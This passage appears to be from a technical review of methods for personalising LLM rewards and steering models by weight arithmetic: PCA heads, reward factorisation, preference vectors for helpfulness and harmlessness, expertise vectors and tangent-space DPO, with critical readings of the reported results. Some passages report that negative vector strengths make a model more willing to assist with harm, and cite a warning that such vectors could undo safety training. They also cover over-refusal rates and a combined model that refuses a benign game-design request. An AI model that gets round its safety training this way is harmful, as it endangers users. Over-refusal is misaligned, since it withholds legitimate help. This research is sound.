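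The gain depends on the features. On RewardBench, with 15 pairs for adaptation, the components raised accuracy from 73.3% to 81.4% for Gemma-2B but only from 87.1% to 88.5% for Llama-3-8B. With the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on RPR was 79.6%, against 74.6% for the single head and 63.0% for random heads. This is the best evidence for PCA, because random heads scored below the single head there and so cannot explain the gain. The paper's text gives the improvement over the single head as 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those figures match the improvement over random heads. The paper's table implies improvements of 9.4% and 6.7% over the single head.

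In all these tests, a "user" is a benchmark category, such as humour. Five pairs from the humour category are far more consistent with each other than five choices by one person on unrelated subjects would be, so the results are weak evidence of how fast the method adapts to real people.

### Orthogonal components and named preferences

The components are orthogonal by construction, but they can still entangle preferences because PCA chooses its axes by variance. Take the earlier directions for economics, a = (1, 0), and fairness, b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that responses vary independently and equally along each. The principal components are then a + b and a − b. Moving along the first increases both economics and fairness, while moving along the second increases economics and reduces fairness. Neither component matches a named preference, and raising fairness alone requires a mixture of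 the two. If a and b were orthogonal and equally variable, every pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would fit equally well, so PCA's choice would be arbitrary.

The results also show that the preferences people would ask for are mixtures that share many components, although the components themselves are perpendicular. Component 9 was the best head for humour and tied for the best on user-friendliness, and component 12 was the best for both narrative and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues found that the weights for narrative correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and linguistic creativity, and at −0.35 with those for scientific rigour.

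Sometimes the features hardly distinguish two named preferences. Eldagla and colleagues had a Claude model write contrasting texts for eleven concepts and computed a direction for each. The safety and values directions had a cosine of 0.98. The directions also depended on which model wrote the texts. When a different Claude model followed identical instructions, the new repetition direction had a cosine of −0.25 with the original, although both sets of texts were correct on inspection. A component's cosine with a concept is therefore an unreliable basis for naming the component.

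The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the first head as aligned with the majority preference. This fits the RewardBench results, where the first component slightly beat the trained head overall (73.5% against 73.3%). Nothing in the derivation implies this alignment. It probably arose because the features came from a model already trained to score responses, so good and bad responses differed strongly along the direction that model had learned.

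### Learning a basis from many users

PCA doesn't use the identity of the person who made each choice. If the dataset records it, one can learn the directions from the ways in which people disagree. All users then share K basis rewards R₁ to R_K, and each user has a short list of weights w, a preference profile that comes from data rather than from a request:

r_user(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y)

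*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) obtains both the basis and the user weights by factorising a table with one row per user and one column per comparison. Barreto and colleagues point out that people only have to rank responses, not explain their criteria. However, the basis directions are again unnamed. Eldagla and colleagues note that multiplying the basis by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single basis direction has no fixed meaning.

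**Prototypes.** *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by an ideal point in feature space and assumes that people prefer the response closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes. For an ideal point a and response features f, the squared distance is ‖f‖² − 2a · f + ‖a‖². Only the middle term depends on both the user and the response, so the personal part of the score is again a dot product with a direction.

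PAL works when people's preferences differ strongly. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pictures and simulated two groups with opposite tastes in colour. PAL predicted 95.2% of their choices, against 75.4% for a single shared reward model. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five. Chen and colleagues attribute this small difference to strict annotation rules, which ask annotators to apply given criteria instead of their own. The project that collected the summary choices also kept only annotators who agreed sufficiently with its researchers.

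**A low-rank basis.** In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn the basis and the weights together, constraining the weights to be positive and sum to one. For a new user, they keep the basis fixed and fit only the weights. They reported a gain of ten points for new users on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. These new users supplied fewer than four examples each on average.

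That gain came from an error in the released code. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a Python list, so brackets and quotation marks showed which response had been rejected. After they corrected the error, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model they started from. The LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published figures.

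*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) retested the same methods on a smaller base model. Its own method represents each user as a probability distribution instead of a point, so that it can give less weight to uncertain estimates.

| Accuracy for new PRISM users | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
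|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | – | 61.6% |

The new method beats a single reward by 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9 across runs. For simulated users with very diverse preferences, it wins by 4.6 points (95.1% against 90.5%). Methods of this kind clearly find individual differences that researchers build into simulated data, but it is much less clear that they find any in real data.

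Eldagla and colleagues tried to work out why. They allowed negative weights so that one direction can represent opposite preferences in two users. PCA needs both signs for the same reason. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, one direction with signed weights scored 89.0%, while LoRe needed two directions to reach 88.8%. On real data, deleting all individual adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Fitting these adjustments to new users, with five pairs from each, made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the common direction.

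They then planted opposite preferences for two groups in PRISM's own features, with 15 pairs per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This much data is therefore enough to detect a strong difference along one direction, but weaker differences, or ones that vary with the topic, could still go undetected. Strict annotation rules are a less convincing explanation here than for the summaries, because PRISM deliberately collected varied opinions on value-laden topics.

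Even the common direction isn't unique. Fitting it separately to each half of the users in another dataset gave two directions with a cosine of only 0.37, but they scored responses almost identically (a correlation of 0.92). Comparing two groups' values by the angle between their reward heads could therefore suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

### From a reward direction to different text

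The simplest way to make a reward head affect the output is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that one response scores 70 for helpfulness and 80 for verbosity, and another scores 60 and 30. A user who cares only about helpfulness gets the first. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), which rewards helpfulness and penalises verbosity, the scores become

0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 80 = 8 and 0.8 × 60 − 0.6 × 30 = 30

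and the user gets the second. Helpfulness falls by 10 points, although the user asked only for less verbosity. The two rewards are perfectly separate in this example, so the spillover comes from the available responses. A short answer with a helpfulness of 70 would avoid it, but selection can't create one.

Training can change which responses the model writes in the first place. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) train a single model to follow any requested direction, which they call Directional Preference Alignment. They first train a reward model on separate ratings, so each of its axes has a name. Then they repeatedly draw a prompt and a direction such as (0.8, −0.6), write the direction as numbers in the model's instructions, and generate several responses. They train the language model on the response that the reward model scores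 highest for that direction. After several rounds, a user can change the trade-off by typing different numbers.

An earlier method, SteerLM, has users request specific ratings, such as a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. There may be no response that satisfies both, as with a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the model then behaves unpredictably. Users who specify a direction avoid this problem because they request only the best available trade-off. But training rewards only the attributes in the direction. If correctness isn't one of the axes, a model can become less correct as it becomes more concise, and the score won't reflect the loss.

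Later studies have reused this reward model. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its own mixtures of helpfulness and verbosity with it and by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use it to select responses but have GPT-4o-mini judge the results, a more independent check.

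Mao and colleagues tested whether the trained model follows unusual requests as well as common ones. For each request, they generated five responses from other directions within 30 degrees of the requested one, selected the best according to the original request, and compared it with the best of five responses generated from the requested direction. With the Directional Preference Alignment model and UltraFeedback prompts, the responses from neighbouring directions won 53.4% of comparisons when the requested direction was 20 degrees from pure helpfulness, and 69.1% when it was 45 degrees away, where verbosity counts as much as helpfulness.

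Mao and colleagues attribute the effect to directions that were rare in training. However, the largest effect, 94.3% at 45 degrees, came from a Mistral model that had not been trained on directions, and only on HelpSteer2 prompts. The effect may instead arise because using several different instructions produces more varied responses to choose from. A comparison with five reworded versions of the same request would distinguish between the two explanations.

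## Helpfulness and harmlessness as vectors added to the weights

Directional Preference Alignment trains a single model to serve every profile. Another approach is to train a separate model for each preference and mix their weights afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained several copies of one model by reinforcement learning, each on a different reward, and then averaged the copies:

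θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_N θ_N

The λs are non-negative and sum to one. Averaging works for these copies because they share a pre-trained starting point and stay close to it, whereas it fails for networks trained from scratch. In a test with LLaMA-7B on news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The mixtures scored above the straight line between the two specialised models' scores, and came close to the results of training a new model for each weighting of the rewards.

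Because the λs sum to one, raising the share of one model always lowers the share of the others, so a soup can't strengthen one preference without changing the rest. The preference vectors of Liang and colleagues don't have this restriction because each has its own strength, which can also be zero or negative.

### Training towards a preference and against it

The method needs preference pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Liang and colleagues took about 74,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which uses the same annotation procedure as *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe, then rank the two responses on helpfulness and, independently, on harmlessness.

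The vectors then take three steps:

1. Swap the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, which gives a second dataset for each preference without any new annotation.
2. Train four models with DPO from the same starting weights θ_base: towards helpfulness, against it, towards harmlessness and against it.
3. Subtract the weights of each opposed pair, φ = θ₊ − θ₋, and add the results to the starting model.

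The new model is

θ_new = θ_base + w₁φ_helpful + w₂φ_harmless

The starting model had learned to follow instructions but hadn't been trained on preferences. Adding another preference takes two more training runs and doesn't change the existing vectors. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply the same subtraction to models trained on contrasting writing styles.

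### What the subtraction removes

Let τ₊ and τ₋ be the changes in weights from training towards and against a preference. Each consists of a shared part c and an opposed part d:

τ₊ = c + d and τ₋ = c − d

Subtracting gives φ = 2d, so whatever both trainings do regardless of the labels cancels out.

The starting model gives both responses an equal implied chance of being preferred, so swapping them reverses the gradient of the DPO loss, and the two trainings start in exactly opposite directions. *MAPES* (2026) uses this initial gradient to merge separately trained models, by checking for each parameter which model's update agrees best with its own preference. The shared part to cancel appears only as training continues and the two models move apart.

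The size of c depends on the cosine between τ₊ and τ₋, which Liang and colleagues found to be between −0.47 and −0.71. If both changes have the same length, c accounts for a fraction (1 + cosine)/2 of each one's squared length, or about 15% to 27%. The subtraction therefore removes a real but minor part of each change. It also produces a longer vector: under the same assumption, φ is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as τ₊. Adding φ at strength 1 therefore pushes the model well past the point it reached when trained towards the preference, whereas adding a task vector at strength 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model.

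The subtraction keeps every trait that correlates with the label. In the toy model of helpfulness and length, training towards the label gives h + 0.6b and training against it gives −h − 0.6b. Their difference is 2h + 1.2b, whose cosine with length is still 0.51. Length remains because it changes sign with the label and is therefore part of d.

The DPO vectors are very reproducible. Across three random seeds, vectors for the same preference had an average cosine of about 0.999 on the Llama models and at least 0.979 on Mistral-7B. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the cosines were only 0.257 and 0.208. A model trained with PPO learns from responses it generates itself, so small differences between runs can grow, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of responses. The PPO vectors may still affect the text in similar ways, since different vectors can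 have the same effect. The consistency of the DPO vectors is weak evidence that they contain only the intended preference, because a length component that comes from the data would reappear with every seed.

### Results on three models

Liang and colleagues added both vectors at strength 1 and compared the result with four other methods. Reward Soup averages a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, both trained with PPO, in equal parts. Safe-RLHF, from Dai and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm below a limit. BFPO trains one model with a DPO-like loss and changes the target for each pair depending on whether its responses are safe. DPO-safe-first uses the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise.

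A reward model scored helpfulness and a cost model scored harm, and the harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so a positive harmlessness score means the response counts as safe. Zero has no comparable meaning for the helpfulness score.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: helpful | Harmless | Llama-3.1-8B: helpful | Harmless | Mistral-7B: helpful | Harmless |
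|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 0.456 | 4.757 | 1.814 | 5.573 | −1.805 | 2.900 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.936 | 5.041 | 1.577 | 5.444 | −3.688 | 1.692 |
| BFPO | 1.010 | −1.582 | 0.739 | −1.594 | 0.445 | −1.517 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.893 | −0.168 | 0.718 | −0.445 | 0.381 | −0.472 |
| Preference vectors | 1.385 | 3.585 | 2.003 | 3.250 | 1.342 | 2.465 |

Preference vectors had the highest helpfulness on all three models. Reward Soup was more harmless than preference vectors on all three, and Safe-RLHF was more harmless on both Llama models. BFPO and DPO-safe-first stayed on the unsafe side of zero, although DPO-safe-first is designed to prioritize safety.

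GPT-4o rated each method's answers to 817 harmless factual questions from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). Preference vectors averaged 0.101, compared with 0.189 for Reward Soup and 0.212 for Safe-RLHF. Part of the harmlessness of these two reinforcement-learning methods therefore probably comes from refusing too much. BFPO had the lowest average (0.065) but also the worst harmlessness scores. Volunteers with a background in machine learning ranked four methods' responses to 50 questions for each preference. The table shows how many of its pairwise comparisons each method won.

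| Method | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Refusal of benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 0.189 |
| Safe-RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 0.212 |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 0.065 |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 0.101 |

These results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of subtracting opposed models. Reward Soup differs from preference vectors in both its training algorithm and its arithmetic. It also applies half of each trained change, while preference vectors apply nearly twice the change. The experiment compares only one mixture from each method, and Reward Soup might have come closer with more weight on the helpfulness model. A fairer test would vary the strengths in both methods and compare the trade-off curves. Most of the results also come from a single run.

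### Scoring models trained on the same data

PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model* scored helpfulness, and its *Beaver's Cost Model* scored harmlessness. According to their model cards, both were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the same dataset the preference vectors come from. If its annotators tended to find longer answers more helpful, for example, the helpfulness vector would make answers longer and the reward model would give them higher scores for their length.

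The toy model gives an idea of how large this error could be. With a correlation r between the labels, the helpfulness vector is h + rs, where s stands for harmlessness. A clean harmlessness scorer would register a change of r. A scorer trained on the same labels measures along s + rh, so it registers

(h + rs) · (s + rh) = 2r

The scorer doubles the spillover, so when r is positive, the two preferences seem to support each other more than they actually do. Scoring on held-out pairs, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a way to evaluate merged models, doesn't solve this, because held-out pairs from the same dataset contain the same correlations.

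The shared data could favour the competing methods even more. Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF learn by maximising the scores of a reward model and a cost model, and Liang and colleagues describe the same training recipe for those models as for the ones that evaluate the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, Reward Soup leads in harmlessness by 2.3 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons. The volunteers saw hardly any difference in harmlessness (win rates of 58.6% against 52.2%) but a large one in helpfulness, where the scores differ by only 0.19 points. This check is rough because the win rates include comparisons with all the other methods, but it suggests that reinforcement learning raised the harmlessness score more than it raised harmlessness as people judge it.

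GPT-4o's ratings don't depend on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rated preference vectors highest for helpfulness (6.09 out of 10, against 5.81 for Reward Soup) but lower than Reward Soup for harmlessness (8.04 against 8.60). The overall ranking therefore doesn't depend on the shared data. But GPT-4o did not score the tests of different strengths or additional preferences, which matter most for whether one preference can change alone. A reward model trained on other annotators' judgements of other prompts would be better for scoring those tests.

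### Varying the strengths

To test how well the vectors control the model, Liang and colleagues applied the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors at five strengths each, from −1 to +1, producing 25 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores for both preferences changed fairly smoothly with the strengths. Negative strengths made the model less helpful or more willing to assist with harm. The researchers see a legitimate use for them with neutral preferences such as verbosity, because some users want longer answers and others want shorter ones.

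They also raised both strengths together and tested the model on common-sense questions. Accuracy held up at moderate strengths and was highest around 1. This rules out broad damage at the default setting, but not damage to abilities that multiple-choice questions don't measure, such as writing a long, coherent answer.

Liang and colleagues attribute the small trade-off between the two preferences to the angle between the vectors. The cosine between φ_helpful and φ_harmless was 0.382 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.396 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.339 on Mistral-7B. Vectors from different seeds are almost identical, so an overlap of this size can't be noise. The researchers conclude that the two objectives are partly aligned.

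The overlap may instead come from the selection of pairs. Both vectors use the same responses and differ only in the labels. Early in training, when the contributions of different pairs roughly add up, let A be the sum over pairs on which the labels agree and D the sum over pairs on which they disagree, signed by the helpfulness label. Helpfulness training then moves the weights by A + D, and harmlessness training by A − D. Their dot product is

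(A + D) · (A − D) = ‖A‖² − ‖D‖²

The cosine is positive if the agreeing pairs contribute more than the disagreeing ones. Adding more pairs in which the helpful response is also the harmful one would lower the cosine and could make it negative, even if the definitions of helpful and harmless stayed the same.

The dataset's prompts also limit what these results show. Language models wrote over three quarters of them, from guidelines for 19 categories of harm (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*). The helpfulness labels therefore mostly concern risky requests, and the helpfulness vector may represent something narrower than helpfulness in everyday conversation. The earlier DPO experiments by Bhandari and colleagues support this, since training for helpfulness increased harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF but reduced it on HH-RLHF. A small trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on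 PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore only weak evidence that the trade-off is small in general.

As with economics and fairness earlier, the two vectors partly point the same way, which makes it harder to get more of one preference and less of the other. For vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.396, a request for (1, 1) moves the model by 1.40 along each vector, but a request for (1, −1) moves it by only 0.60. A toxicologist who wants fuller answers with fewer warnings would therefore get less than half the effect that someone who wants more of both would get. A finer grid, with strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, did show mild trade-offs, as increasing the strength of harmlessness didn't consistently improve helpfulness, and vice versa.

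In one example from Liang and colleagues, adding both vectors makes the model refuse a request that it answers with either vector alone. The request is for ideas for the escape stage of a video game about a robbery. With the helpfulness vector, the model suggests sneaking past the store clerk and looking for an unguarded way out. With the harmlessness vector, it objects to the premise but still suggests hidden paths to the exit. With both, it refuses on the grounds that one can't design a game with any cruel behaviour in it, even simulated. This is a single example, but one wouldn't expect a refusal from averaging the two separate answers.

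### Adding a third and fourth preference

Liang and colleagues measured such effects more systematically in a test with four preferences on Llama-3.2-3B. They added a vector for honesty and another for counselling, meaning emotionally supportive answers like a psychological counsellor's. The honesty scores were as follows.

| Vectors | Without counselling | With counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | −1.17 | −1.86 |
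| Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | 0.35 | −0.07 |

Without the honesty vector, counselling lowers honesty by 0.69. This is spillover, an unrequested change. The honesty vector alone raises the score by 1.52. If the two effects added up, the score with all four vectors would be −1.17 − 0.69 + 1.52 = −0.34. The actual score was −0.07, and the difference of 0.27 is due to interference. With the honesty vector present, counselling lowers honesty by only 0.42.

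Spillover can also be welcome. Adding the honesty vector to the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27. That gain of 0.88 is more than three quarters of the gain from the first two vectors together, which had raised helpfulness from 0.25 to 1.39. But it also means that changing the strength of the honesty vector changes helpfulness, so someone who wanted an honest model with unchanged helpfulness would have to reduce the strength of the helpfulness vector to compensate.

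Another version of the experiment replaces honesty with "AI-likeness", a preference for professional answers from a model that acknowledges being an AI, over answers that imitate a person. The AI-likeness vector comes from a dataset on human-likeness with the labels reversed.

| Vectors | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | AI-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.248 | −2.272 | −4.573 | −0.026 |
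| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.385 | 3.585 | −1.923 | 0.675 |
| The same, plus counselling | 1.037 | 2.909 | 6.489 | 0.122 |
| The same, plus AI-likeness | 1.424 | 3.463 | −3.696 | 2.605 |
| All four | 1.607 | 3.163 | 4.730 | 2.582 |

The effects on the counselling score add up almost exactly. The counselling vector raises the score by 8.412 and the AI-likeness vector lowers it by 1.773, which predicts a score of 4.716 with all four vectors. The actual score is 4.730, so the AI-likeness vector affects the counselling score but doesn't interfere with the counselling vector there. The prediction for helpfulness is less accurate. The counselling vector lowers that score by 0.348 and the AI-likeness vector raises it by 0.039, which predicts 1.076, but the actual score is 1.607. This interference of 0.53 is larger than either separate effect.

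Spillover and interference need different corrections. If the vectors' effects add up, one can measure each vector's spillover once and choose strengths that cancel it. If the vectors interfere, the effect of each depends on which others are present, so measuring them one at a time isn't enough. The scores come from separately trained models and have no common scale, so the table can't show whether counselling gains more than helpfulness loses. Liang and colleagues also trained the counselling and AI-likeness scorers on the same datasets that supplied those vectors.

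They also measure interference from the weights alone. For each weight matrix, they find the eight directions that account for most of each preference vector and calculate how much the directions of different vectors overlap. The total rises from 0.41 for helpfulness and harmlessness to 1.08 with counselling added, 1.16 with honesty added instead, and 2.33 for all four. They describe this as growing interference, but much of the growth comes from the number of pairs being compared, which rises from one to three to six. The averages per pair are 0.41, 0.36, 0.39 and 0.39, so adding vectors doesn't seem to make each pair overlap more.

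The total loss in performance can still matter to users. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) re-examines the original task vector experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, in which models with two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised models' performance and models with all eight kept 91.2%. One model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4%. Combining preferences could lose more performance, since the tasks had far less in common than preferences do.

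### Vectors for professional expertise

*MEAV* (Shahriar, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses plain task vectors from preference training, with no opposed models. The preferences are levels of expertise in medicine, finance and law. For each of about 38,000 questions, a Claude model wrote an expert answer, a generic answer and one that politely avoids the question. The researchers trained with a variant of DPO, ranking expert answers above generic ones and generic answers above avoidance. They then varied the strength of each vector in Mistral-7B-Instruct and counted how often the model gave each type of answer the highest average probability per token.

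Changing the strength of a single vector can move the model from expert answers through generic ones to avoidance within that vector's field. At a strength of 0.5, the medical vector made the expert answer the most likely for 95% of medical questions, and at −1.2 it made avoidance the most likely for 84%. Generic answers were harder to produce. Even at the best strength, −0.7, they were the most likely for only 44% of questions, with the rest split between expert answers and avoidance.

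However, the medical vector barely distinguishes medicine from the other fields. The next table shows the share of questions for which the expert answer was most likely and the share for which avoidance was most likely.

| Strength of medical vector | Medicine: expert | Avoidance | Finance: expert | Avoidance | Law: expert | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
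| 0 | 75% | 0% | 81% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 26% | 30% | 59% | 1% | 58% | 10% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 84% | 3% | 77% | 8% | 74% |

At a strength of −1.2, avoidance increased by 84 points in medicine and by an average of 75.5 points in the other two fields, so only 8.5 points are specific to medicine. At −0.7 the difference is 24.5 points, which suggests that moderate strengths separate the fields better. The effect probably extends beyond medicine because the expert, generic and avoiding answers in the training pairs differ in the same way whatever the subject, so the vector mostly represents how fully to answer a question.

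Spillover also makes it hard to set the three fields independently. Shahriar and colleagues tried 9,261 combinations of strengths and found settings that reached 22 of the 27 possible profiles (three levels in each of three fields). They counted a profile as reached if the requested level was the most common one in each field, which can mean little more than a third of questions. For the profile that avoids medical and legal questions but answers financial ones as an expert, the best setting gave the requested level for 57% of medical, 56% of financial and 36% of legal questions. A model trained specifically for that profile gave it for at least 90% in every field.

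The search took about 155 hours, compared with an estimated 1,944 hours to train all 27 models, so the method still saves a lot of computation. But it loses much of the simplicity of the weighted sum, where the strengths come directly from a user's profile. Here the right strength for medicine depends on what the user wants in finance and law, and finding it takes thousands of evaluations.

Expertise was easier to separate from safety than one field of expertise was from another. When Shahriar and colleagues added the medical vector to a model already trained for safety, increasing the vector's strength from −1 to 1 raised accuracy for expert answers by 81 points, while safety accuracy varied by only 11. In the original model, the medical vector changed safety accuracy by no more than one point, but the legal vector lowered it from 58% to 53% at a strength of just 0.3, and to 49% at −1.4.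 The paper nonetheless reports that the vectors change safety in that model by no more than one point.

They also made a safety vector from pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF with one safe and one unsafe response. At strength 1, it raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the safe response from 53% to 93%. Negative strengths gave inconsistent results and never made the model fully unsafe, which the researchers connect to the dataset's lack of graded safety levels. Another reason could be that they made the vector without a model trained to prefer unsafe responses. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, the changes from training towards and against a preference have a cosine of −0.47 to −0.71, so reversing the first is a poor substitute for the second. The weak effect of negative strengths offers little protection against misuse, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that someone could design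 a vector specifically to make a safety-trained model produce harmful output.

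## Separating preference vectors in weight space

Shahriar and colleagues' medical vector mostly represented how fully to answer a question, whatever the subject. To keep unwanted content like this out of a preference vector, researchers have tried removing a shared component after training, training a simplified model in which updates add exactly, and confining each preference to its own part of the weights.

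### Removing a shared component after training

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tried to reverse a model's ranking of two values without retraining it. They used GPT-4o to generate 12,000 dilemmas, 4,000 for each of three conflicts: honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, and autonomy against honesty. Each dilemma has two options, one for each value. A Gemini model proposed edits to about a third of the dilemmas, and they used machine translation to produce versions in Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. Colleagues helped them write a separate test set of 60 dilemmas.

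Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered almost at random and often picked whichever option came first. The researchers fine-tuned them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two small matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. This raised accuracy above 98% on held-out dilemmas and above 90% on dilemmas written by people.

Subtracting the resulting task vector τ from the base weights made the model write nonsense, although it was expected to reverse the preference. Fine-tuning had also taught the model to answer with "A" or "B", and the subtraction reversed that skill too. In the earlier notation, τ = c + d, where c is the shared part and d is the opposed part. Giving the model the opposite preference requires adding c − d to the base weights, but subtracting τ adds −c − d.

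The algorithm estimates c from a different conflict. For example, to reverse a preference for honesty over justice, it can use two models trained on conflicts between justice and autonomy, one to prefer justice and the other to prefer autonomy.

1. Average the task vectors of the two opposed models, so that their preferences cancel: c = ½(τ₊ + τ₋).
2. Measure how much of c the original vector contains: α = (τ · c)/‖c‖².
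3. Project it out: d = τ − αc.
4. Add the instruction component and subtract the preference: θ_new = θ_base + γ₁c − γ₂d.

A grid search on 400 development dilemmas sets γ₁ and γ₂. The method assumes that different value conflicts share one instruction component, and that what remains after the projection is the preference.

The reversed versions of the 3-billion-parameter model kept at least 97% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, except on honesty against justice in Hindi (85%). Those of the smaller model kept at least 93% on justice against autonomy and at least 80% on the other two conflicts. These percentages overstate the success, because guessing already gets half the answers right. For example, a model that keeps 80% of a 98% accuracy gets about 78% of the answers right, which is only about 59% of the way from guessing to full fine-tuning.

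The experiment doesn't show that the projection itself helps. Substituting step 3 into step 4 gives

θ_new = θ_base + (γ₁ + αγ₂)c − γ₂τ

The projection only changes the coefficient of c, which the grid search chooses anyway, so a search over plain combinations of c and τ could find the same models. The results still show that a preference can be reversed if the model keeps its ability to follow the answer format.

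Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to get "honesty over autonomy" by combining the vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy". Accuracy stayed near chance even after an extensive search over vector strengths. If honesty, justice and autonomy had their own directions a, b and e, the two vectors would be a − b and b − e, and their sum would be the desired a − e. If a, b and e were orthogonal and equal in length, the angle between the two vectors would be 120 degrees. The researchers instead found that the preference vectors were nearly orthogonal, which suggests that they share no direction for justice. Each vector seems to represent one conflict between values, so none obviously corresponds to a user's emphasis on a single value.

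### Training in the tangent space

Removing a component afterwards leaves open whether the remaining vectors add. Mete Erdogan's *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* addresses this with TS-DPO, which applies DPO to a linearised copy of the model. The first-order formula is

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δθ

where f gives the model's logits and J(x) contains their derivatives with respect to the weights, evaluated at the starting weights θ₀. TS-DPO treats the right-hand side as the model and trains only Δθ, once for helpfulness and once for verbosity. The combined model is then

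f(x; θ₀) + λ₁J(x)τ_helpful + λ₂J(x)τ_verbosity

In the linearised network, the effects of preference vectors add exactly because J(x) doesn't depend on their strengths. In the real network, changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer outputs w₂w₁x. If both weights start at 1, raising either by 0.5 gives 1.5x. Raising both gives 2.25x, but adding the two separate changes to the original output gives only 2x. The linearised network also gives 2x because it leaves out the product of the two changes.

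When the updates' effects on the logits add exactly, the updates don't interfere there, but spillover is still possible because the verbosity update may itself change helpfulness. The effects on the generated text still don't add, because choosing a token is a nonlinear step and each choice affects the next.

Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs for each preference, using UltraFeedback for helpfulness and HelpSteer2 for verbosity, with the aim of shortening answers. As a baseline, he added the task vectors of two ordinary DPO models. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token. The helpfulness vector has a strength of 1 throughout the table.

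| Strength of verbosity vector | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: verbosity | TS-DPO: helpfulness | TS-DPO: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 27.9% | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 79.3% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 42.3% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 44.9% | 43.7% | 73.9% | 41.9% |

Half a step of the verbosity vector reduces helpfulness accuracy by 40 points with ordinary DPO, while five full steps reduce it by less than 5 points with TS-DPO. But verbosity accuracy stays below 50% with both methods, so even the steered models usually give the longer response the higher probability.

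The ordinary DPO updates for helpfulness and verbosity had cosines close to zero in most layers, and the TS-DPO updates had even lower cosines. Near-orthogonality therefore didn't prevent the collapse. The two methods also used different learning rates, each chosen on validation data, which may explain part of the gap.

A reward model also scored answers to 100 prompts, and these results are less clear. For TS-DPO, increasing the strength of the vector for shorter answers from 0 to 1 made answers more verbose, raising the verbosity score from 55.1 to 59.7. At a strength of 5, the score fell to 20.6. Helpfulness rose from 51.8 to 56.6 and then fell to 44.7. For ordinary DPO, the scores are hard to trust, because the helpfulness vector alone scored 31.5 for helpfulness in one series of tests and about 51 in two others.

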